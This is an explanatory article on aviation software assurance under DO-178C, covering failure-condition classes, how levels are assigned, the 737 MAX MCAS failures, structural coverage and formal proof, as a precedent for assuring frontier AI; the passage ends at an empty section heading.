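# DO-178C assurance levels, the certification of learned systems in aircraft, and what they show about assuring frontier AI

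## What are aviation's software assurance levels?

Aviation's software assurance levels are five grades of rigour, from A to E, for building and checking the software that flies on aircraft. The grade depends on the worst effect that a software failure could contribute to. Level A is for software whose failure could bring down an aeroplane. At level E, a failure would at most interrupt a passenger's film, and the developer has to give the regulator little more than a justification for choosing that level. The levels come from DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators in Europe and the United States accept as a way of showing that software is fit to fly. Engineers devised it for programs that people write line by line. Regulators are now working out how far it can apply to neural networks, and it is an obvious precedent for deciding how much evidence to demand before people rely on the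 most capable AI systems.

### Who certifies aircraft, and where DO-178C comes in

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Their main instrument is the type certificate, which approves the design of a model of aircraft, engine or propeller. The approval is conditional. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, a finding that a particular disaster will not happen in service holds for aeroplanes built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures.

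The rule behind the levels is section 25.1309 of the US regulations. Its European counterpart, CS 25.1309, appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a compilation of neighbouring rules and their guidance. Both require that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure be able to cause one. Neither specifies how a manufacturer should prove this, so the agencies recognise means of compliance, methods they will accept for showing that a design meets a rule.

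The recognised method for software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a non-profit standards body in Washington, published it on 13 December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the equivalent ED-12C the following month. DO-178C is the fourth edition. The first sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential, the second used levels 1 to 3, and the third, DO-178B, introduced levels A to E in 1992. The FAA and EASA both recognised DO-178C in 2013, and in 2017 they reissued their guidance in matching form after two years of joint work with industry (Aviation Today, 2017).

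The FAA's guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. A company may propose another method, but the European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires the alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety and the agency to approve it for each product. If a company chooses DO-178C, the FAA expects it to satisfy every objective for the software's level.

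Both agencies approve software only as part of the aircraft, engine or piece of equipment that carries it. At levels A to C, the source code is part of the approved design. When a developer wants to change approved software, the FAA asks for an analysis of what the change affects, and then for any new verification the analysis shows is needed.

DO-178C covers only software and does not explain how to assign its level, so developers use it alongside other standards. Two of these come from SAE International, an engineering society. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole, including the assignment of levels. ARP4761A describes methods of safety assessment, such as fault trees, which trace a feared outcome back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. DO-254 does for complex electronic hardware roughly what DO-178C does for software.

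### The five failure conditions

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The analyst has to take account of the phase of flight and of bad weather or other adverse circumstances. The FAA and EASA sort failure conditions into the same five classes:

- No safety effect. Passengers or cabin crew may suffer inconvenience, but the aircraft can do everything it could before and the pilots have no extra work. A dead entertainment system is the usual example.
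- Minor. Safety margins shrink slightly, or the crew has slightly more to do, well within its abilities. The FAA mentions position lights and public address systems as equipment that may have only minor failure conditions.
- Major. Safety margins shrink significantly, the crew's workload rises significantly, or occupants suffer physical distress and possibly injuries. Losing the fire protection in a cargo hold is an example. The loss harms nobody until a fire starts, but the FAA wants any single failure that causes it to meet the criteria for a major condition.
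- Hazardous. Margins shrink by a large amount, or the pilots are so overloaded that nobody can count on them to do their tasks accurately, or a small number of people other than the flight crew suffer serious or fatal injuries. An attitude display, which shows pilots whether the aircraft is level, can produce a condition in this range if it is badly wrong and gives no warning. EASA generally counts an error of more than 5° in pitch or 10° in roll as dangerous, and sets the same limit on its probability as for hazardous conditions.
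- Catastrophic. Several people die, usually with the loss of the aeroplane; two deaths are enough. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, gives the flight control computer as the typical system whose failure could have this result.

A failure condition's class depends on the effect of the failure, not on whether regulations require the equipment. Position lights are required, yet their failure may be only minor. The FAA notes that automatic flight systems can have catastrophic failure conditions, even though no regulation requires an autopilot.

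The two regulators have not always used the same classes. Europe inherited "hazardous" from older British requirements, while FAA guidance long implied a similar class called "severe major". The United States did not add the hazardous class to its rule until the revision of 27 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

### Levels, targets and objectives

Each class of failure condition has a limit on how often it may occur and a matching software level. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, for instance that the tests cover the requirements. The table combines the FAA's targets with Umer's objective counts.

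| Software level | Worst failure condition | How likely the condition may be | Target for the condition, average probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) or less | 69 |
| C | Major | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) or less | 62 |
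| D | Minor | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) or less, for reference only | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | No requirement | No target | None |

The targets apply to large transport aeroplanes; lighter aircraft have separate rules. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, "about" means that the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the stated figure. Minor conditions require no such calculation. The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C, the largest increase between levels. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, and much of its extra work comes from having to meet the shared objectives more thoroughly.

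The one-in-a-billion figure rests on rough estimates that go back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so the combined probability of all its catastrophic system failures could be at most 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total would have required adding up every such failure on the aircraft. To avoid this, the regulator assumed that there were a hundred and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. EASA's guidance describes the hundred as an arbitrary assumption.

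The figure is a fleet average. An analyst divides the number of times the condition is expected to occur, over the whole life of all aircraft of the type, by the total hours they will fly. If a type flies 50 million hours, a catastrophic condition exactly at the limit has an expected count of 0.05, or about a one-in-twenty chance of ever occurring. The FAA has kept the figure because the safety of aircraft in service has been acceptable with it, but it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as satisfying the rule if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The figures apply only to hazards that are "statistically controllable".

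### Why software has a level and no failure rate

Software errors are not statistically controllable in that sense, so the fourth column of the table applies to failure conditions of systems and not to the programs inside them. A developer of level A software does not have to show that the program goes wrong less than once in a billion hours, and level A is not a claim that it does.

Engineers can't predict when a particular relay or pump will fail, but they can measure how often failures occur across thousands of similar parts. They can then multiply the probabilities of separate failures to estimate how often they will occur together. In an FAA example with two failures, one may already be present but undetected. If the chance of that hidden failure is 1 in 1,000, and the second failure occurs about once in a million flight hours, the combination occurs about once in a billion flight hours.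 Designers can reach such low rates with ordinary parts this way, but only if the failures are independent.

Software does not wear out. A mistake in its requirements, design or code is there on the first flight and takes effect whenever the right inputs occur. Because every copy of the program contains the mistake, two computers running identical software protect against a broken chip, but if the program mishandles some combination of speed and altitude, both will mishandle it at the same moment. A commenter in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) pointed out that a development error can therefore defeat redundancy and lead to a catastrophic condition without anything having failed. One could define a rate at which the fatal inputs occur, but nobody can estimate it for a mistake that hasn't been found.

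Developers can test a simple device until they have found every mistake, and the FAA still allows this. For complex systems, the agency considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system might be in, or impractical, because there are too many. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years.

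So regulators turned to how the software is made. The FAA defines development assurance as the planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the consequences of an error could be, the more of this work a system needs. An assurance level sets how much is required, but the resulting failure rate is unknown.

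The probability and the level for each class appear in the same row, so they are easy to confuse, but each is set by the severity of the failure condition and not derived from the other. EASA ran into this confusion when it proposed adding the levels to the part of its guidance that sets safety objectives. One commenter in the EASA consultation welcomed the idea because many organisations believed that they had only a probability target. After doing the work for a level, these organisations asked what probability they could claim for it, a conversion the commenter called "theoretically and practically incorrect". Boeing worried that the proposed wording would encourage that reading, and Airbus objected that assigning a level was not a safety objective. EASA's view was that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a degree of confidence in the process,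 such as level A, but it withdrew the passage as too controversial. The text it kept makes the level "commensurate with the severity" of the failure conditions and attaches no number to it.

### Learned systems and frontier models

All of this presupposes that somebody specified the software's behaviour and then wrote the code. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data instead. For example, a neural network that finds runways in camera images is a fixed calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers give it thousands of pictures in which people have marked the runway, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the network's answers come close to the marks. The engineers can freeze the numbers before the system enters service so that it no longer changes, but it still recognises runways by a rule that nobody wrote.

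A frontier model is a far larger learned system. It is among the most capable models of its time and is general-purpose, meaning that people can use it for many tasks its developer did not individually specify. The leading models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The runway finder has a single stated job, known in aviation as its intended function, whereas one frontier model may draft a contract for one user and write software for the next.

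## How is a level assigned, and what if it is wrong?

Under ARP4754B and ARP4761A, engineers assign levels from the top down, from the aircraft's functions to the parts that perform them. They start with a functional hazard assessment, which the FAA describes as a systematic examination of the functions of the aircraft and its systems to identify the failure conditions that could arise if one of them fails or malfunctions. The manufacturer should do this early in the design and update it as the design develops.

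### From functions to components

The engineers first list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway or showing the pilots their altitude, without yet considering how the aircraft will perform them. They then consider how each function can fail. It may stop, work incorrectly, or operate when nobody wants it to. Whether the crew gets a warning often matters a great deal, because pilots who know that an instrument has failed will use another. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition in its own right and presumes that it is major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

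Next, engineers classify how severe each failure's effect would be in each phase of flight. Failed wheel brakes do no harm at cruising altitude but may do serious harm on a short, wet runway. Bad weather or a long diversion can make the effect worse. It may be milder if another system still does the same job, or if the crew can recognise and deal with the problem. Engineers also have to examine functions together, since two failures that are each minor or major alone may be catastrophic together.

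A function's level is set by the worst class it receives in any phase, and it determines how rigorously the developer writes and checks the function's requirements. The engineers then propose an architecture and work out, often with fault trees, which pieces of hardware and software could cause each failure. Each piece gets its own level. *Release of ARP4754B*, a guide by the consultancy DMD Solutions, traces this two-stage allocation to the previous edition, ARP4754A.

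By default, a component takes the level of the most critical function it serves. ARP4754B allows a lower level when a failure condition can arise only through errors in two or more independent components. If the condition is catastrophic, the developer must build either one component to level A or two to level B, and any others in the combination to at least level C. If the condition is hazardous, the developer must build either one component to level B or two to level C, and the rest to at least level D.

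This credit has limits. No component may have a lower level than its own worst effect requires. Splitting a component into smaller pieces doesn't earn a second reduction, so a catastrophic condition always needs one component at level A or two at level B. The developer must also demonstrate the independence with the rigour of the original level.

To count as independent, the components must have separate requirements, because two teams working from the same mistaken requirement will both implement the mistake. They must also have separate designs and code.

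### An example: displaying airspeed

Suppose the function is to show the pilots their airspeed. Flying too slowly stalls the wings, and flying too fast can damage the aircraft. In the simplest design, one probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and one computer converts it to an airspeed and sends it to both pilots' screens. The classes below are illustrative; on a real project the manufacturer would agree on them with the regulator.

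| How the display fails | Taxiing | Cruise | Approach in cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed disappears | No safety effect | Major | Hazardous |
| Airspeed is wrong, with a warning | No safety effect | Major | Hazardous |
| Airspeed is wrong, with no warning | No safety effect | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The bottom right-hand cell determines the level. Pilots on approach who trust an airspeed reading that is too high may slow down until the aircraft stalls, too low to recover. The function is therefore level A, and so is the software that calculates the airspeed.

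Even with Level A software, this design is not acceptable, because an insect in the probe could put the same wrong airspeed on both screens, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. So the manufacturer adds a standby unit with its own probe, computer and small display. The unit also compares its airspeed with the one on the main screens and warns the crew when they differ.

An unnoticed wrong airspeed on approach is still catastrophic, but it now happens only if the main computer is wrong and the standby unit fails to reveal the error. If the two are independent, the manufacturer can build the main software to level A and the standby software to level C, or both to level B. An error in the main computer alone is also less severe, because the crew gets a warning and has another instrument. The crew still needs a way to tell which reading is right, such as a third source or a procedure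 for checking airspeed against engine power and the angle of the nose.

If the manufacturer saves money by running the same airspeed program in both units, it loses the credit, and both copies would have to be level A. One mistake in the program could make both readings wrong by the same amount, so comparing them would show no difference. Separate programs do not help if ice blocks both probes at once. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

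### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. On both, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the measured angle passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Lion Air flight the faulty sensor read about 20° higher than the other, and on the Ethiopian flight about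 59° higher. MCAS responded to these readings as its requirements specified, but the requirements and the hazard assessment behind them were wrong.

Two 2019 reviews reconstructed that assessment. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

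Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it should not. The NTSB found that Boeing classed this as major in normal flight, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. A separate analysis classed a condition as hazardous, which means it may occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing met that target partly by using a 1-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The review team thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

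The "major" classification depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately retrim, moving the stabiliser back to take the load off the controls, and would follow a memorised procedure where one applied. Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

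The expected speed of response also came from FAA guidance, but that guidance was meant for test pilots, who were to wait before correcting a simulated fault, typically one second for recognition and three for reaction. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so in four seconds it would move it 1.08°, which a pilot should be able to overcome. On the accident flights, the first unwanted movements lasted nine or ten seconds. The review team found no study supporting the guidance, whose three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Working airline pilots in a NASA study had taken substantially longer to respond, even to events they were expecting.

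Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a false sensor reading, so the pilots had only the movement to deal with. On the accident flights, the false reading that led to the movement also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect the pilots' response.

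The day before the crash, a different crew survived the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft by switching off the electric trim, though only after several activations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that a third pilot riding in the cockpit had worked out what was happening and told them what to do. So pilots could respond roughly as Boeing expected, but not quickly or reliably enough to justify the classification.

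Boeing also expanded the role of MCAS during development, from tight turns at high speed to low-speed flight, after flight tests revealed unacceptable stall behaviour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the low-speed values entered the software requirements at revision D and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E, but the safety assessment was not updated after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that no update was necessary. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after Boeing decided on the change in March 2016, and did not change its classification. The documented safety assessment doesn't seem to include that re-evaluation.

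Boeing also judged several false activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully retrim after each. The Lion Air flight had more than 20 in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

A higher software level would probably not have prevented either crash, because it would have meant more thorough checks that the program met its requirements, and the program did meet them. The severity class mattered more because it affected which designs were allowed. If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out a design that one bad sensor could trigger. In its *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), the House committee argued that relying on one sensor already violated an FAA requirement.

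### Why nobody corrected the classification

The FAA was poorly placed to catch the error. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents, and that the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to a unit inside Boeing, including the approval of MCAS safety documents that the agency had at first kept for itself. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw that unit, which had about 1,500. The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

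In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff blame faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They also argue that the regulatory system itself is flawed if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international team had made a similar point a year earlier, that compliance with every rule does not ensure safety when complex systems interact in ways nobody foresaw.

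It is harder to settle how much of the fault lay with the method and how much with Boeing's use of it. Boeing had agreed to follow ARP4754A, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found many instances where it had not met the standard's objectives. An engineer who followed the method properly would have reopened the assessment when MCAS changed. But a conscientious engineer could have taken the assumption of a four-second response from official guidance.

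### What changed afterwards

The FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft's return to service listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and makes only one correction each time the angle becomes too high.

The FAA revised its guidance on safety assessment in 2024, partly to carry out an instruction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020. The guidance calls for clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. A manufacturer that relies on crew action should now verify that pilots will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and should consider what happens if they act late or not at all. If the pilots can't be relied on, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

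The guidance also states that it is not currently feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so specialists have to use their judgment, sometimes with the help of simulator or flight tests. In 2019, the NTSB had asked the FAA to develop robust tools for checking assumptions about pilots, noting that a joint FAA and industry study had found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002.

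The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule issued with this guidance, mainly concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. Until then, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft on which a latent failure could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such latent failures where practical and limit the risk from those that remain. The rule was not a response to the MAX crashes, since the advice behind it dates from 2010 or earlier and the NTSB recommendations it addresses all predate the crashes. It would not have corrected a false assumption about how quickly pilots react.

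### What the method presupposes

To assign a level, engineers need a finite list of the system's functions. An aircraft's functions are few and stable enough to list, but engineers can still miss the significance of a change. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the engineers never assessed MCAS as one complete function.

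They also need to know what each failure would do. Tests and simulations can help, but only if somebody thinks to include the right failure. Boeing had analysed a worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not redo the analysis when it added MCAS, and it missed that a false reading from one sensor had become dangerous by itself.

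Finally, the class depends on who or what will use the output, and how. Boeing justified keeping some older features of the 737 by arguing that MAX pilots would have experience with the previous model. But some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to it as a new pilot. Boeing misjudged its users even though they were all licensed pilots doing a known job. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know who will use it or what they will use it for.

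## What must a developer show at each level?

DO-178C is largely a method for showing that software does what its requirements specify, as the MCAS software did. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and found that the standard treats correct software as safe software. This is generally a mistake, but it is justified if a separate safety process has already put everything that safety needs into the requirements. If the requirements are bad, a developer who follows DO-178C may produce software that implements them correctly but is unsafe.

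The standard sets objectives but lets developers choose how to work. A team may finish all the requirements before it writes any code, or build the software in short cycles. Either way, it has to produce a chain of evidence linking the aircraft's requirements to the instructions in its computers.

### From requirement to code and back

Spoilers are panels on top of the wings. Pilots raise them in flight to descend faster, and they rise after landing to put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. A simplified chain for software that controls them might look like this:

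- System requirement: the spoilers must extend after landing, and whenever the pilot pulls a lever.
- High-level requirement: the software must command the spoilers to extend if the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are at idle, or if the pilot has pulled the lever.
- Low-level requirement: the software must treat the wheels as on the ground once sensors on both main landing-gear legs have detected weight for a fifth of a second.
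- Source code: the programmer writes these rules in a programming language.
- Object code: a program called a compiler translates the source code into instructions that the aircraft's processor can execute.

High-level requirements describe how the software behaves at its boundary with the rest of the system, as the certification specialist George Romanski tells Wong in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them.

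Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Some tests use normal inputs, while others check robustness, for instance by feeding the software a physically impossible sensor reading.

The developer also records links between the steps, in both directions. Each requirement should link forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If either link is missing, somebody has forgotten something. Each piece of code should link back to a requirement, and code without that link has no documented reason to exist.

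A software designer chose the delay of a fifth of a second, which isn't in the system requirement, perhaps so that a brief jolt to a sensor would not raise the spoilers. DO-178C calls a requirement that doesn't come from the step above a derived requirement. The developer has to report it to the people responsible for the system's safety assessment, because they may know of a landing on a short, wet runway in which the delay matters.

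### How the demands grow

At level D, the developer treats the software largely as a black box. Reviewers check that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent and compliant with the system requirements. Tests must show that the object code meets the high-level requirements, withstands abnormal inputs and works on the intended computer.

Level D does not require anyone to verify the source code. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), written for the previous edition of the standard, state that the existence of object code implies the existence of source code. If a developer wanted to use existing software at level D, the FAA told its reviewers to confirm that source code existed but, with a narrow exception, not to assess its quality.

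This makes it easier to use commercial software. The FAA's example was a navigation system running on a commercial operating system. Losing the navigation function may be a minor failure condition, while showing a misleading position is usually a major one. If the developer can show that a fault in the operating system could cause a loss of navigation but not a misleading position, the operating system needs to meet only level D.

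At level C, the developer must also show that the software's internals have been checked. Reviewers check the low-level requirements, the architecture and the source code, and testers also check the object code against the low-level requirements. The developer must set written standards for requirements, design and code as well. These additions raise the number of objectives from 26 at level D to 62.

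Level C also introduces structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. The first measure, statement coverage, requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. The tests must also exercise the ways the software's components pass data to one another and control one another's execution.

Statement coverage is easy to satisfy. One simulated landing, with the wheels on the ground and the throttles at idle, executes the command that extends the spoilers. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between those two conditions, the test would still pass. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, regard statement coverage as a minimal requirement at best, and quote a textbook author who calls it "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

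Level B adds seven objectives. Three concern whether the requirements and design suit the computer that will run the software, and three concern whether reviewers and testers can verify the low-level requirements, architecture and code. The seventh is decision coverage. A decision is a true-or-false expression that the program uses to choose what to do, and the tests must make each one come out true at least once and false at least once.

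The larger change at level B is independence, meaning that someone other than the author verifies the work. At level C, programmers may check their own code, although quality assurance staff outside the development team still audit the process. At level B, someone else must check that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, that the high-level and low-level requirements are accurate and consistent, and that the tests achieve the required coverage. Level A requires independence for more of the checks.

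Independence takes a lot of people. Umer describes a company where five to ten developers make level A flight control software. Another 12 to 20 specialists handle testing, quality assurance, configuration management and dealings with the regulator, and other engineers write system requirements and build simulators.

Level A has two objectives that level B lacks. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The other requires the developer to find and verify any object code that does not trace directly to the source, because the compiler may generate such code. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an estimate that tests covering every source statement in a program with a lot of logic might execute 75% or less of the object code. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes tracing object code to source as a long-standing difficulty because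 few tools supported it.

It is hard to say why an objective starts at one level and not another. According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. But members agreed little on why they were necessary, and least of all on why objectives were assigned to particular levels.

### MC/DC on one decision

The spoiler rule combines three conditions, each of which is either true or false:

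- A: the wheels are on the ground.
- B: the throttles are at idle.
- C: the pilot has pulled the lever.

The spoilers should extend if "(A and B) or C" is true. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough. Each is named for the values of A, B and C in order, so in TTF, A and B are true and C is false.

| Test | Wheels on ground (A) | Throttles at idle (B) | Lever pulled (C) | Spoilers extend? |
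|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C.

Decision coverage would need only two tests, such as TTF and FTF. But both would also pass if the programmer had left out the throttles and the lever and written just "A". Testing every combination would take eight tests.

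The more conditions a decision has, the more tests MC/DC saves compared with testing every combination. A decision with *n* independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests. For 36 conditions, that minimum is 37 tests, while testing all of the about 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

Decisions that large exist but are very rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five pieces of level A equipment from two aircraft models. Of about 20,000 expressions, two had 36 or more conditions. About 81% had only one, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. Even so, many developers in an industry survey thought the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant, as Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision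 Coverage*.

MC/DC does not catch every mistake, even in a decision this small. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "A and (B or C)". All four tests still pass and still achieve full MC/DC. The faulty version behaves differently only when the pilot pulls the lever in flight, when it fails to extend the spoilers. A tester working from the requirement would very likely try this, because it is one of the lever's main uses, but a tester who stopped once coverage reached 100% could miss it.

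### What coverage finds

For this reason, DO-178C uses coverage to check the tests, not to produce them. Testers first write and run tests for all the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests reached.

A complete set of requirements-based tests can still leave parts of the code untested, because testers may not know how the programmer implemented a requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of software that has to report when a stop light is red. One programmer might check whether the red lamp is on, while another might check that neither the green nor the yellow lamp is on. Both versions satisfy the requirement in normal use, but the second contains a decision with two conditions, and a tester who had the first version in mind might not exercise both.

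Suppose the tests for the spoiler software never reach a few lines that lower the spoilers again if the aircraft bounces on landing. There are several possible explanations:

- A test is missing. The requirements cover bounces, but nobody tested one, so the testers add a test.
- A requirement is missing. The programmer knew that bounces were a problem and dealt with them without telling anyone. The developer has to write the requirement down, pass it to the safety assessors if it is a derived one, and test the code against it.
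- The code should not be there. It may be left over from another aircraft, for example, in which case the developer removes it.

The developer is not supposed to close a coverage gap by reading the untested lines and writing a test that executes them. A tester who does so tends to treat whatever the code does as correct. Tests written from the code also can't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, since that requirement has no code.

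One of the main reasons to measure coverage is to find unintended code. Requirements-based tests can show that the software does what it should, but they are poor at showing that it does nothing else. If the tests pass and have also exercised all the code, a hidden function is less likely. It is still possible, because a line that behaves properly in one test may behave differently with other inputs.

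### Proof in place of tests

A mathematical proof can cover all the inputs. Formal methods are techniques for stating requirements mathematically and proving that a design or program satisfies them. Trying to prove that the spoiler rule is correct would cover all eight combinations and reveal the misplaced brackets. For a program that processes numbers, a proof could cover more inputs than anyone could test.

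DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proofs to meet many objectives they would otherwise meet by review or testing, including showing that code satisfies its requirements. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property may be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must also show that it holds for the object code. A developer who replaces tests with proofs must also replace structural coverage, by showing that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code.

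Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof applies to a mathematical description of the software and the processor, and the physical processor may not match that description.

Airbus was using proof in place of some tests before DO-333 existed. Its engineers used a tool called Caveat to prove that individual C functions in part of the A380's software met their low-level requirements. These proofs replaced the unit tests, which run each function separately.

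### Configuration control and the regulator's reviews

Every test result, review and proof applies to one version of the software. If a programmer changes a line, the evidence may no longer be valid. DO-178C therefore requires configuration management at every level from D upwards. The developer labels each version of each item, controls changes, tracks reported problems until somebody resolves them, and archives everything necessary to rebuild the software years later, including the compiler, because another version might produce different object code from the same source. The developer also has to ensure that only authorised software gets loaded onto the aircraft.

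The regulator looks at this evidence while the developer is still producing it. The FAA's 2011 guidelines set out four reviews, known as stages of involvement:

1. The planning review takes place once most of the plans and standards are complete. Reviewers ask whether the plans, if followed, would satisfy the standard, which at the time was DO-178B.
2. The development review typically takes place when at least half of the requirements, design and code are ready. Reviewers check whether the developer is following the plans.
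3. The verification review typically takes place when at least half of the verification and testing data are ready. Reviewers check whether the tests will achieve the necessary coverage of requirements and code.
4. The final review covers the finished version and any problems that are still open.

The FAA could combine reviews or add more. Its involvement was low for level D software and medium or high for level A, depending on factors such as the developer's experience and the novelty of the design. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted part of the chapter on reviews to give staff more flexibility. *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced that version and lets the number and scope of reviews vary by project. Umer still describes stage-of-involvement audits as part of the process.

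The FAA describes sampling as the primary means of assessing compliance, so reviewers do not read everything. A reviewer might pick one system requirement and follow its links through the software requirements, design, source code and object code to the test results. If a link is missing or a test does not match its requirement, the developer has to explain why.

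## How strong is the evidence that the process works?

Level A software has no measured failure rate, and nobody can run a test long enough to confirm one as low as one in a billion flight hours. Yet the safety record is very good. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, knew of no crash in passenger service attributed to a software error. He still concluded that nobody knew exactly how well the process worked, or why.

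### How long a test would have to run

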